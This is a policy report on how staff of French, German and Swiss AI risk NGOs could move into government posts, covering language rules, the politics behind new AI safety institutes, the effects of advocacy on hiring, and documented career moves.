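Pour Demain lists helping with the summit's agenda among its achievements, but the government's announcements do not mention it. Other organisations have more visible roles. The business association digitalswitzerland is an official partner (*Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*). The government invited the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and peace, to host a launch event with 40 participants in Zurich in April 2026 (ICT4Peace, 2026). The foundation's founder, Daniel Stauffacher, a former Swiss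 ambassador, moderated a roundtable there with two serving ambassadors, one from OFCOM and one from the EDA. The findings went to a meeting in Bern two weeks later as *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026). ICT4Peace was close to the officials in charge partly because its founder had once been an official himself.

Civil society groups can also take part in the "Road to Geneva", a series of events before the summit. If Pour Demain organised one, its staff would work with the OFCOM and EDA officials who may be hiring later. OFCOM and the EDA are involved in both the summit and the consultation on the AI bill, which is due in spring 2027, weeks or months before the summit. If they run short of staff, that is probably when an analyst who already knows the subject would have the best chance of a temporary contract.

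## Working languages and who they exclude

Someone can lead policy analysis at a French AI risk NGO without speaking French. In May 2026, CeSIA advertised for a head of policy analysis, who sets the agenda for its policy writing, with the note "French not needed". The same advert sought people "Fluent in French and English" for its two other posts, in operations and in communications, where staff answer French journalists.

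It was reasonable for CeSIA not to require French for this post. The organisation advises the EU, the UN and the OECD as well as the French government, much of the research on AI risk is in English, and the recruit could work remotely from anywhere in the EU or the UK. Requiring French would have ruled out many people with experience in the field.

The arrangement works less well as preparation for a French ministry. The head of policy analysis is responsible for private briefings, and a briefing for a French minister normally has to be in French. Someone who doesn't know French could decide on the argument and check the evidence, but a colleague would have to write the text. After three years, that person might know more about AI policy than most officials in Paris but still be unable to draft a short note for the minister.

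The advert only sets a minimum, and the successful candidate may well speak French. CeSIA's director and its earlier head of policy both had French careers behind them. But in a team this small, even a few people without French would matter. If two people in a team of seven can't join a ministry because they can't write French, the expected rate of moves to the state falls from one every three years to roughly one every four.

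The language requirements at the other three organisations are unclear. KIRA's article calling for a German institute appeared in German, so its policy staff presumably write German well. Pour Demain advertises in English and does much of its work in Brussels, where English is often enough.

### What the ministries ask for

The French constitution makes French the language of the Republic, and Germany's Administrative Procedure Act makes German the official language of the authorities. Neither specifies how well an applicant must know the language, which depends on the job.

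Staff on a policy desk need a very good command of the national language. Officials inherit files that may hold years of letters, legal opinions and notes from other ministries, nearly all in that language. They negotiate over single words with colleagues who have used those words throughout their careers. The German word *Sicherheit*, for example, means both safety and security. A note on *KI-Sicherheit* could be about a model that escapes human control or about a hacker who steals customer data, and within DE-AISI the first is closer to BNetzA's work and the second to BSI's. A foreign analyst with a good language certificate might miss the ambiguity, or spend a week on a note that a German colleague would finish in an afternoon.

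Job adverts don't always state which languages a job requires, or at what level. In France, the DGE asked for fluent English from its deputy AI coordinator, but the job included written work for parliament, which plainly required excellent French as well. No German advert found so far states a required level of German, but that isn't good evidence that employers are flexible about it. BSI accepts applicants of all nationalities, which doesn't mean it accepts people who can't read its files in German.

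Two Swiss adverts are more explicit, although both are for technical staff. In jobs.ch's *Senior Data Scientist* (2025), the federal IT office asks for good knowledge of a second official language and treats English as an advantage for technical reviews and documentation. In the Bundesverwaltung's *Data Scientist or AI Machine Learning Engineer*, the Swiss federal administration offers a one-year fellowship to build a chatbot that answers Defence Group employees' personnel questions. Candidates need very good knowledge of one official language and preferably a passive knowledge of another.

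| Post | Language condition |
|---|---|
| CeSIA, head of policy analysis | French not needed |
| CeSIA, communications and operations posts | Fluent French and English |
| DGE, deputy to the AI coordinator | Fluent English |
| Swiss federal IT office, senior data scientist | Good knowledge of a second official language; English an advantage |
| Swiss Defence Group, innovation fellow | Very good knowledge of one official language, preferably passive knowledge of a second |

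English is not enough for either Swiss post, even though both involve building AI systems. The fellow would work with large language models but would also have to prepare data from personnel files and talk to the people who use them. An English-speaking engineer from CeSIA or Pour Demain could have the right technical background and still fail the language condition.

### The Swiss language targets

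Switzerland has four national languages: German, French, Italian and Romansh. The first three are full official languages of the federal government, and Romansh has a more limited official role. The Federal Council's 2010 ordinance, the *Verordnung über die Landessprachen und die Verständigung zwischen den Sprachgemeinschaften*, which it tightened in 2014, sets a target range for each language group's share of federal staff. Offices should aim for the same ranges among managers. The federal administration applies the ranges without a time limit.

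| First language | Target share of staff | Actual share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 68.5–70.5% | 69.7% |
| French | 21.5–23.5% | 23.0% |
| Italian | 6.5–8.5% | 6.9% |
| Romansh | 0.5–1.0% | 0.5% |

The actual shares come from the Bundesverwaltung's personnel statistics. In 2024 the administration as a whole again met every target, but some offices and management levels did not (Bundesverwaltung 2025). The Bundesverwaltung's *Die Mehrsprachigkeit der Schweiz kurz erklärt* (2024), a short guide to multilingualism, reports large differences between offices, with Italian and Romansh speakers usually in short supply. A few offices with many Italian speakers can bring the average up to the target while most others stay below it.

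To help meet the targets, offices must advertise vacancies in German, French and Italian, and if one language group is under-represented, the advert must say that its members are especially welcome to apply, according to the Bundesverwaltung's reporting form for departments. Under the ordinance, employers must consider applicants from every language group for interview if they meet the objective criteria. If candidates are equally qualified, the office gives priority to the one whose group is under-represented there, especially for management posts.

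Staff also need a second official language. Ordinary employees need as much of it as their job requires. Middle-ranking staff need good active knowledge of a second official language and, if possible, passive knowledge of a third. The third language is compulsory for senior staff and for middle managers who lead a team. English doesn't count towards these requirements because it is not an official language.

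In practice the administration tolerates many exceptions. The ordinance lets an office appoint a manager who does not meet the language requirements if it takes steps within a year to improve the manager's language skills. The Bundesverwaltung has figures for 2022 for the departments that contain the four main AI policy offices. Among middle-ranking staff who did not lead a team, 66% met the requirements in OFCOM's department, 77% in the justice department, 80% in the Chancellery and 82% in the foreign affairs department. Among those who led a team, the share was between 39% and 45% in all four. Weak French therefore does not necessarily rule a candidate out, although the head of section may still prefer a rival with good French.

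### A candidate from a German-speaking think tank

The language targets probably wouldn't help a German-speaking analyst from Pour Demain's Bern office who applied to OFCOM. German speakers were already within their target range across the administration, and the ordinance lets the other language groups exceed theirs. The analyst would get priority only in an office with too few German speakers. Such offices may exist but are probably uncommon.

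The targets probably won't do much harm either. Another language group gets priority only when two candidates are equally qualified, and few applicants will have spent three years on the risks of advanced AI. If OFCOM wanted that experience, it could choose the analyst over a less experienced Italian speaker without breaking the rule. The tie-breaker would matter more if OFCOM wanted a generalist, because more applicants would be equally qualified.

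The second official language is the more serious obstacle. Someone who learned French at school and has since worked in German and English may read French slowly and avoid writing it. Pour Demain's work in Brussels would improve their English more than their French. They could manage in a junior post and take the administration's language courses, but would find promotion harder without being able to speak and write French well.

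Once hired, German speakers still have an advantage despite the targets. According to the Bundesverwaltung, they can use their own language almost everywhere in the administration, while Italian speakers usually cannot. The rules might give a French-speaking NGO analyst a little more help in some offices, but the analyst might then have to work in German more often than intended.

### Where English may be enough

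Technical evaluation is the most promising field for someone who doesn't speak the national language. Most benchmarks and model documentation are in English, and the code is the same in every country. DE-AISI's exchanges with foreign institutes are presumably in English too. A researcher who helped build CeSIA's BELLS benchmark could do a large part of an evaluator's work with little French.

Some evidence suggests that state employers accept English as a working language in practice. Participants in a 2026 pilot study of the Swiss administration described technical and scientific teams whose members come from several countries and increasingly work in English. In France, CNRS and Inria gave English titles to research vacancies on language models, which suggests that they hoped for applicants from abroad. This evidence is weaker because a job advertised in both languages may still require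 French.

No known post in a ministry or national AI safety institute in the three countries explicitly waives the national language requirement. Research centres seem more likely to waive it than ministries or security agencies. Even a technical unit has to buy equipment, follow security rules and explain its results, and a data scientist at PEReN who investigates an algorithm may also have to brief a minister on it.

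English can also be the right language for some tasks in a policy job. The Swiss ordinance allows the government to conclude treaties in English when the matter is urgent or English is customary in the field, though it should still aim for an original in an official language. An official at the Directorate of International Law could negotiate a text on AI in English and then defend it to another department in German. NGO staff who work only in English are prepared only for the negotiation.

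Analysts fluent in both English and the national language therefore have the best prospects. They can read an evaluation by the British institute, question its methods with the people who carried it out, and write a note on it in German or French. KIRA's staff seem well placed for this because they have written for both international and German readers.

### Whether AI translation lowers the barrier

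If a language model can produce a decent French note from an English draft, the language requirement might matter less than it used to. The best evidence from the three countries is a Swiss pilot study by Benli-Trichet, Kübler and Stojanović (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The federal delegate for multilingualism commissioned it from the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau. The researchers reviewed documents from Switzerland and other multilingual administrations, analysed the legal rules, and held two focus groups in October 2025, each with about twenty people from different federal offices, ranks and language backgrounds. One group discussed management and policy, and the other discussed everyday language use.

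The Swiss federal administration already uses machine translation routinely. In *Digitale Transformation Schweiz*, a Federal Chancellery presentation, Tschan (2026) puts the administration's use of DeepL Pro at a million standard pages a month. Benli-Trichet and colleagues cite an internal survey from 2024 in which 99% of respondents used machine translation and 47% used it every day. Most of this use is for internal correspondence. Professional translators still handle official publications, and their number rose from 325 full-time equivalents in 2019 to 354 in 2024.

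Participants thought that translation tools such as DeepL could open posts to French- and Italian-speaking Swiss whose German is weak, and to highly qualified technical specialists from elsewhere in Europe who speak no German. One Italian speaker said they had received a CV from someone who spoke Italian and French but no German. They could not imagine hiring such a person without DeepL, but with it they thought "why not?". Some offices that struggle to find specialists already put technical skills first and hope that the recruit will learn the language later.

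The effect seemed smaller for managers, whom participants still expected to understand their staff's languages and cultures well. Meetings also remained difficult, because people who exchange fluent emails through DeepL may struggle to follow each other in person. Translations still need checking, so staff increasingly need to recognise a good sentence in another language instead of writing one, and colleagues with strong language skills may end up correcting everyone else's texts. The head of policy analysis who speaks no French would be unable to tell whether an AI-written French note for a minister was right.

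Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than translation quality for AI risk specialists who rely on machine translation. Federal guidance limits machine translation to informal communication without sensitive information or personal data, according to Benli-Trichet and colleagues. A specialist who deals with unreleased test results or intelligence on AI-assisted attacks would need to work on text that staff are not allowed to put into the tool. A secure system on the government's own servers could remove this restriction, but it would not help in meetings.

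The study cannot show whether any of this has changed who gets hired. It records the opinions of about forty people with an interest in the subject and has no figures on applications or appointments before and after DeepL arrived. A manager who says "why not?" in a focus group may still choose the German speaker. The study also did not examine AI policy posts, and some of the complaints about translation quality may already be out of date.

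The administration may have better data. According to the Bundesverwaltung, the departments received detailed figures on applications and appointments by language group in spring 2025, after parliament asked for an analysis comparing the two. If the success rate of applicants with little German has risen since then, and risen most in offices that rely heavily on translation tools, that would support the participants' view. The next evaluation of the language policy is due at the end of 2027.

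The Swiss experience probably applies only partly to Paris and Berlin. The Swiss administration lets staff work in German, French or Italian, so a recruit with poor German may have colleagues who write to them in French and a manager who expects to need a translation. In a French or German ministry, nearly everyone else shares one language, so a newcomer who struggled with it would need a translation tool all day and would be the only person in the meeting who needed one.

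## How national politics opens and closes posts

Politics largely decides whether ministries have vacancies for people who work on AI risk. Governments tend to create these posts when a minister can connect the subject to something the government already wants, such as protection against cyberattacks, independence from American companies or a successful summit. That priority then shapes the job description. A government that fears cyberattacks hires security engineers, and one that wants national AI companies hires people who understand investment. An analyst who has spent three years studying loss of control over AI may therefore not suit the new posts, even when AI becomes a national priority.

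We inferred this account from decisions and job adverts in the three countries. We found no study that traces individual posts to the politics behind them.

### Germany and the security argument

KIRA's first known public case for more state expertise on AI was fairly broad. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, Privitera and Leicht (2024) wrote on 21 October that AI had grown from a niche topic into a central part of economic and security policy. They said other countries were setting up AI security authorities, recruiting leading technical people and convening expert committees. They saw far too little of this determination in Germany, which still had to implement the EU's AI Act.

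Five months later KIRA had narrowed the argument to national security, and Fox and Leicht limited the institute to risks of that kind, explicitly leaving out the wider social effects of AI. They warned that Germany could be shut out. The Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, had proposed a US-led AI coalition of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, which do not include Germany. Without its own institute, Germany would have to rely on Britain or the United States to share what they learned about dangerous models, and they might not do so in time. Even a willing partner would want someone in Berlin who could understand the findings and act on them.

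The article appeared on 17 March 2025, after the federal election but before the new government took office. It went that day to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office, the economy ministry and the ministry then responsible for digital affairs and transport, according to KIRA's lobby register entry on the project. The interior ministry, which oversees BSI and later helped set up DE-AISI, is not listed as a recipient, though its officials may have read the article in the press.

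In October 2025 a group of researchers also proposed a broader institute, Pralle and colleagues report. This is probably the concept described in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a post by CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI. Three of its seven authors work at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and the others at CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg. One of them, Kevin Baum, wants a "roof" rather than simply another centre. It would connect AI companies, German industry, researchers, standards bodies, BSI, BNetzA and politicians. The group's guiding principle is to enable AI rather than slow it down.

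Bitkom proposes a narrower design, a technical institute that would report regularly to ministries and the National Security Council. Industry associations also want a research mandate clearly separate from the work of existing authorities. According to Pralle and colleagues, the associations believe other bodies already handle labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics competently.

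A "narrow" institute could work on more than cybersecurity. Pralle and colleagues summarise proposals that also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. An institute could therefore ignore most of AI policy and still work on the subjects that KIRA's staff know best.

| Design | Main idea | People it would probably favour |
|---|---|---|
| KIRA | Research and advice on national security risks only | Security policy analysts and technical researchers |
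| Bitkom | Technical evaluation, with regular reports to government | Evaluators first, then a few analysts |
| DFKI group | A roof linking science, industry, standards bodies and authorities | Researchers at existing centres, standards experts and coordinators |
| Government's first phase | A core at BSI and BNetzA, with an emphasis on cybersecurity | Staff the two agencies already employ |

The last column is our inference. Pralle and colleagues think DE-AISI should also examine specialised models that can cause comparable harm, such as a genome language model, trained on genetic sequences, that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. If the government agreed, the institute would need biologists, and a policy analyst with a background in biosecurity would become much more useful.

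In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but decided not to release it publicly because it could find and exploit security flaws. In a test with Mozilla, it found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to CeSIA's newsletter *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. CERTAIN notes that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, and says this gave the question of a German institute "new urgency". It was an example of the dependence Fox and Leicht had described a year earlier. BSI and the digital and interior ministries were already discussing an institute, and on 8 June the National Security Council decided to create one.

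### How much credit KIRA deserves

KIRA asked for a scientific institute that would advise the government on national security and have no regulatory powers. The government has now created something close to that, and a national security body made the decision. KIRA also made its case before Bitkom's paper and the researchers' October 2025 proposal appeared. This is a good record for an organisation with the equivalent of about two full-time lobbyists.

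But most of the design was already known. Britain had opened its institute in 2023. In May 2024 Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which ten countries and the EU supported the creation of such institutes. Pralle and colleagues describe the decision of June 2026 as carrying out that commitment. Fox and Leicht themselves mention an open letter in which German AI researchers had recently called for an institute. Even without knowing of KIRA, the government could have reached much the same result by copying the British model.

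The timing also makes it less likely that KIRA prompted the decision, which came more than a year after the article but within a few months of the Mythos announcement. The government has not yet answered KIRA's more distinctive requests, for a state-owned company and an exemption from the federal pay rules. If it does adopt them, KIRA's influence will be hard to separate from that of Bitkom, which asks for the same things and has far more members and money.

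KIRA may have mattered more by familiarizing officials with an idea before ministers needed it. When ministers suddenly need a response to an alarming event, they usually choose from ideas their officials already know, and KIRA had presented a short, usable one to several departments. But we found no government document that names KIRA as a source, so this is a plausible guess.

Even if an NGO deserved full credit for a policy, that would do little to help its staff get jobs. A ministry can adopt the NGO's proposal and fill the posts with its own people, roughly as happened in DE-AISI's first phase. KIRA's campaign may have created work that its analysts could do, but not improved their chances of being hired for it.

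### The contest for DE-AISI's location

Once the government decided to found an institute, several states wanted to host it. Saarland and Bavaria formally campaigned for Saarbrücken and Munich. Individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt, and Bonn could have offered a place beside BSI's headquarters.

Pralle and colleagues describe Saarland's bid in the most detail. Saarbrücken has a university, DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both BSI and BNetzA. Minister-President Anke Rehlinger, a Social Democrat, offered money, possibly including the institute's rent for a time, and several research institutions signed a letter of support. The opposition Christian Democrats in the state parliament also backed the bid, and their chair, Stephan Toscani, called Saarland "the ideal location". Saarland presented the institute as part of its change into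 a technology region, so politicians there could support it eagerly without having a strong opinion on AI risk.

On 31 August 2026 the federal government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to its own work. Pralle and colleagues think the second phase should be in Berlin too, and note that the government moved the headquarters of the Federal Intelligence Service from Pullach, near Munich, to the capital for similar reasons. But Germany has long spread federal institutions around the country, and Saarland's economy minister has already said that the state will try again.

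The choice of city could matter a good deal to KIRA's staff, who work in Berlin and know people in the ministries there. In Saarbrücken the institute would be close to technical researchers at CISPA and DFKI, but a policy analyst from Berlin would have to move across the country, even though the job consists largely of talking to people in Berlin. The institute could also put its evaluators in one city and a small advisory office in the capital. That would suit analysts quite well, though nobody in government is known to have proposed it.

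### France between safety and sovereignty

French governments have mostly treated AI as a question of industry and independence. The expert commission the government set up in 2023 included Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI. The introduction to its report, *AI: Our ambition for France* (French Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2024), opens with the reassurance that AI "is nothing new". A state with these priorities mainly needs people who can manage investment and training programmes, like the deputy AI coordinator the DGE wanted to hire.

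Two months before the commission reported, the think tank Institut Montaigne published *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), which tried to make safety part of the same ambition. In it, Milo Rignell argued that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced AI safety institutes in late 2023. He wanted the state to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, and to help AI companies manage those risks and comply with European law. He proposed that France begin in 2024 with an evaluation centre that brought together the organisations already active in the field. Parliament could later turn it into an authority by law.

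INESIA looks much like the evaluation centre Rignell proposed, and came a year later. The proposed authority has not been created. Tom David of the GPAI Policy Lab credits a note with the creation of a French institute. If he means the note that proposed the centre, its only named author is Rignell. In any case, anyone arguing for such an institute could already point to the British example by January 2024.

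INESIA was launched when politics was not especially favourable to safety. Ten days later, at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Macron promised that France and Europe would "accelerate". US Vice-President JD Vance told the same summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* Macron wanted to attract investors, so he had little reason to announce a large new body of AI risk specialists that month. This may partly explain why France grouped existing agencies instead, although the money saved is enough to explain it.

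When the AI minister, Clara Chappaz, reported on the summit to the foreign affairs committee, a member asked her about destabilisation and foreign interference through digital technology, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. The member also mentioned a bill on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity that parliament would soon debate. In October 2026, nearly two years after the EU's deadline, the lower house had still not examined it in full session, Loupia reports. Many of companies' future security duties depend on that bill, which would also give officials work to do. Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI while the bill still had no date for debate.

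CeSIA has tried to show that voters want a different priority. In spring 2026 it published a poll it had commissioned from OpinionWay. In the poll, 8% of respondents wanted to speed up the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it for a time. Asked what should guide AI, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. CeSIA also reports that 78% were worried about AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons and 75% about losing control of some systems. Most voters of every political leaning supported the measures CeSIA proposed, including independent audits and mandatory incident reports.

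These numbers come from an organisation that campaigns for such measures, and CeSIA's newsletter does not give the full wording of the questions or the sample size. Half of the respondents chose neither speeding up nor a strong slowdown. More importantly for hiring, people who report a worry in a survey may not vote on it. A minister who does not expect AI safety to win votes is unlikely to fight the budget office for ten evaluators.

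Macron's own position had already begun to shift. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and made an international consensus on AI safety one of its digital priorities. Heads of government met AI company leaders at the Évian summit on 17 June. A larger meeting followed at the Élysée on 9 November, with around 50 people in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

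The guest list shows whom the president considered important. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, also took part. Germany and Switzerland are not on the list. The communiqué names Yoshua Bengio among the researchers but does not name the representatives of civil society. CeSIA or the GPAI Policy Lab could have attended, but we found no evidence either way.

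The meeting's declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is closer to the work of these NGOs than anything the French state said in 2025. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. In France, INESIA's members would presumably negotiate the standards and run the tests. Technical staff would benefit first, though no new posts have been announced so far.

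Sovereignty remained at least as strong a priority. On 2 December the Élysée published another "Paris call", this time for European technological and industrial leadership. The same day, its *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presented a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. Such a programme can employ safety researchers, since European models need testing like any others, but it will mostly need people who can build them.

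### The 2027 presidential election

Macron cannot run again in April 2027, and much of France's recent activity on AI safety depends on him personally. He called the defence council and hosted the November meeting. His successor could drop the subject without repealing anything.

If a new government took office in May 2027, staff at ANSSI, LNE or Inria would keep their contracts and could probably continue most of their work. Advisers in ministers' private offices would leave with their ministers, and the new government would have to fill dozens of these posts within weeks. May 2027 may therefore be the best opportunity in years for an NGO analyst with the right political contacts.

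The candidates' plans for INESIA are not known. One candidate, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, leads Horizons, a party that has worked on AI in general. *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue of the party's magazine, has contributions from the economist Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired the government's AI commission; Chappaz; Anne Le Hénanff, who later took over the AI portfolio; and Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms. The editorial opens by comparing politicians facing technology companies to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors, which suggests that the party worries at least as much about the power of foreign companies as about the safety of their models.

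The campaign could also pull attention towards AI's effect on elections. Ifop's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people in July, found that they mostly associated the use of AI in the campaign with fear and distrust. A serious case of faked videos next spring would increase demand for people who can detect manipulation. France already has an agency for foreign digital interference, Viginum, which, like ANSSI, is part of the SGDSN. Experts on biological weapons or loss of control over AI would gain little if Viginum expanded.

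### Light regulation and coalition government in Switzerland

In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Swiss government chose to combine a narrow bill with voluntary measures. It wanted to strengthen Switzerland as a business location while minimising the risks to society.

Business associations welcomed the plan. A spokesperson for digitalswitzerland told Swissinfo that it struck the right balance, and economiesuisse, the main business federation, said that a framework based on principles would give companies legal clarity. The group AlgorithmWatch called the plan "timid and not very far-sighted" and wanted faster action on sustainability, people's rights and the dominance of a few large companies. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer, thought Switzerland should stay close to the EU's AI Act because Swiss firms that sell in the EU have to follow it anyway.

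None of these reactions concerned the severe risks Pour Demain works on, so it had to raise the subject itself. The debate set business freedom against fundamental rights, and the resulting posts suit lawyers and people who can negotiate with trade associations. The Geneva summit has since given Pour Demain a better chance to raise these risks, because a host government needs to say something about global AI risks whatever its domestic law.

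Switzerland's form of government makes sudden openings rare. Seven ministers from four parties govern together, parliament elects them for four years, and the same parties usually stay in office after an election. Advisers therefore don't leave all at once, as a whole set of them does in Paris in May 2027. A think tank also can't win over one party and wait for it to take power, so it has to persuade ministers and members of parliament from several parties, each of whom can slow a proposal down.

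The government consults widely on important bills and anyone can respond, so even a small organisation like Pour Demain can comment on the AI bill in 2027 alongside economiesuisse. But officials pay special attention to groups that could plausibly force a referendum on a new law, which takes 50,000 signatures. Economiesuisse, a federation of large companies, can collect that many, while Pour Demain, a think tank with a few people in Bern, almost certainly can't. Pour Demain's best hope is therefore a proposal that costs little and offends no party. The motion on the Geneva summit, which has supporters across parliament, fits that description better than a new federal testing institute would.

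If such a proposal succeeds, the next election is unlikely to undo it, so a post created this way would be relatively secure. But creating the post might take ten years, and analysts on short grants cannot wait that long.

### Whether advocacy helps or hurts a candidate

All four organisations try to change policy, which an employer may count for or against applicants from their staff. We found no evidence of how ministries in the three countries have judged such applicants, so both possibilities are inferences.

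The case against hiring campaigners is clearest at CeSIA, which combines expert work with public pressure. CeSIA's newsletter *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* introduces it as an independent centre of expertise and think tank. In spring 2026, Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026) was collecting researchers' views through a sober questionnaire. At around the same time, CeSIA used its poll to accuse the French government of ignoring the public, and criticised France's support for delaying parts of the AI Act. It also promotes a global call for "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross. Another CeSIA newsletter is titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). A senior DGE official who had spent months negotiating the AI Act delay might be reluctant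 to interview the person who wrote CeSIA's press release criticising it.

French and German civil servants must serve any government impartially and show restraint in public. These duties begin when they take the job and do not bar people who campaigned beforehand. Still, a hiring panel may doubt that someone who has spent three years arguing for one policy will give the minister a fair account of the alternatives.

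An AI safety institute has a more specific difficulty, because companies decide whether it may test their unreleased models. A company might be wary of an evaluator who had publicly demanded a pause in AI development. The institute could reasonably answer that the independence of staff it hires from AI companies deserves the same scrutiny. But because it needs the companies' cooperation, they have some informal influence over whom it feels able to hire.

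On the other hand, advocacy makes analysts known to officials. An official who has read an analyst's paper, argued with her at a round table and received useful answers from her knows more about her than a CV would show. This matters most where hiring is personal, as in ministers' private offices in Paris. It matters less at BSI, though being known may still help someone hear about a vacancy early.

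How candidates have advocated probably affects their chances of a post more than whether they have. Fox and Leicht told the government how to build an institution, in language that a security official could have used, and did not attack anyone in particular. This seems very unlikely to disqualify either of them from a post at DE-AISI. A public campaign against the government's main policy is riskier, at least while that government is in office, though it could help a candidate after a change of power.

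Expert opinion is moving too. According to CeSIA, 145 university professors in Germany signed a statement demanding binding safety rules and an international agreement with red lines. If DE-AISI refused to hire anyone who had taken such a position, it would lose much of the academic field it hopes to recruit from.

Publicity also helps and harms the same few people. Directors and heads of policy sign the articles and appear in the press, so officials know them and may distrust them. Junior analysts can usually apply to a ministry without a reputation as campaigners, but the official interviewing them has probably never heard of them.

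## Who has moved, and in which direction

All documented moves between the public sector and these four organisations were into the NGOs. Searches found nobody who had worked at CeSIA, the GPAI Policy Lab, KIRA or Pour Demain and then taken a job in a French, German or Swiss ministry or AI safety institute. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because the searches covered CeSIA's and KIRA's first policy staff but not people who left the other two organisations, and could find only jobs that had been made public.

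The table lists the policy staff known to have held a public post before joining. One of them worked for an EU institution rather than a national one.

| Person | NGO role | Government role | Order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Martinet | Head of policy, CeSIA | French economy ministry, role and dates not stated | Public post first | *Charles Martinet* |
| Anton Leicht | Registered lobbyist, KIRA | Research assistant to a member of the Bundestag, until December 2022 | Public post first | Lobbyregister |
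| David Marti | AI policy lead, Pour Demain | Swiss Federal Office for the Environment | Public post first | *David Marti* |
| Tom David | Co-founder and chief executive, GPAI Policy Lab | Gendarmerie research centre; prefect's office | Public posts first, then Institut Montaigne, then the Lab | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Jimmy Farrell | EU AI policy lead, Pour Demain | European Parliament committee secretariat | Public post first | *Jimmy Farrell* |

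### What they did before joining

Most of these public jobs seem to have been junior or short. Martinet's OECD biography lists the economy ministry alongside a summer fellowship and the European Parliament's external policies department, so he may have spent only a few months at the ministry as a student. Leicht worked for one member of parliament, which gave him experience in the Bundestag but not necessarily in a ministry.

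According to Institut Montaigne, David helped the chief of staff to the prefect of Yonne, south-east of Paris, with security policy and crisis management. In February 2023 he joined the think tank as a research assistant, a job a senior official would not normally take. Marti trained in physics and data science. His role at the environment office is not public.

Only Farrell's earlier job was clearly about AI. He worked on the AI Act for the Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee, so he already knew the law that Pour Demain wanted to influence. The other four brought some knowledge of how public bodies work. These NGOs mostly hired people who had tried public service early in their careers and left before reaching a senior post, so they have not drained national governments of AI specialists.

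The published career histories of five other policy staff or directors include no government post. Segerie comes closest, with a 2021 research internship at Inria, which later joined INESIA, but he worked on brain imaging there. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*, and KIRA's register entry lists no earlier public office for him or Privitera. The other two, Jared Perlo and Su Cizem, were policy analysts at CeSIA.

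### Where people went afterwards

The known departures have been to other non-profits. Cizem is now a visiting analyst in London, where she works on international AI governance, according to The Future Society's *Su Cizem*. The Future Society is a non-profit that specialises in AI policy. Tech Policy Press' *Jared Perlo* describes Perlo as a senior policy analyst at CeSIA and a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. He held the fellowship alongside his CeSIA job, so it was not necessarily a departure.

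CeSIA named four people with policy titles in its launch announcement: Martinet, Perlo, Cizem and Jérôme Barbier. Searches found no evidence that any of them later worked for a French state body or the EU's AI Office.

Leicht is a fellow at an American think tank, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Anton Leicht*. KIRA still named him as a lobbyist in June 2026, so he may hold both roles. His Carnegie biography mentions earlier work in "parliament, government and public affairs" in Germany and the EU, without dates. This is unlikely to mean that he moved from KIRA into government, because KIRA listed him in the register in both December 2025 and June 2026, and the only public post recorded there is the one in the Bundestag. An older government job, or one outside the federal level, would fit both sources better.

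In his CV, *Charbel-Raphaël Segerie*, Segerie writes that former participants in CeSIA's and ML4Good's programmes have gone to the EU's AI Office, LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation) and MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. This is the strongest public claim that one of these organisations supplies staff to a public employer, but he gives no names or numbers. If even one of the people at the AI Office had been a CeSIA analyst, that would be a move into public service, though at the EU rather than in a national ministry.

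Movement of staff is easier to see between French non-profits. Segerie ran the AI safety unit at EffiSciences before he co-founded CeSIA. David, who now runs the GPAI Policy Lab, helped to launch EffiSciences, and according to CeSIA's announcement, Siméon Campos of SaferAI also co-founded it. EffiSciences, a small association, thus played a part in the careers of people who lead three other AI risk organisations. No ministry has a comparable record of recruiting from any of these four organisations.

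People who write influential proposals do not always move into government. Milo Rignell called for a French AI authority while at Institut Montaigne in early 2024. Later that year he was listed on CeSIA's board, with his affiliation given as LightOn, a French AI company. He knew the subject and had helped to design a public body for it, but the state had not yet created one that could employ him.

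### What an empty record can hide

Junior officials are the hardest to find. The German digital ministry's organisation chart of 1 May 2026 (BMDS 2026) lists the minister, the state secretaries, their private secretaries and the heads of offices, so a desk officer hired from KIRA would not appear on it.

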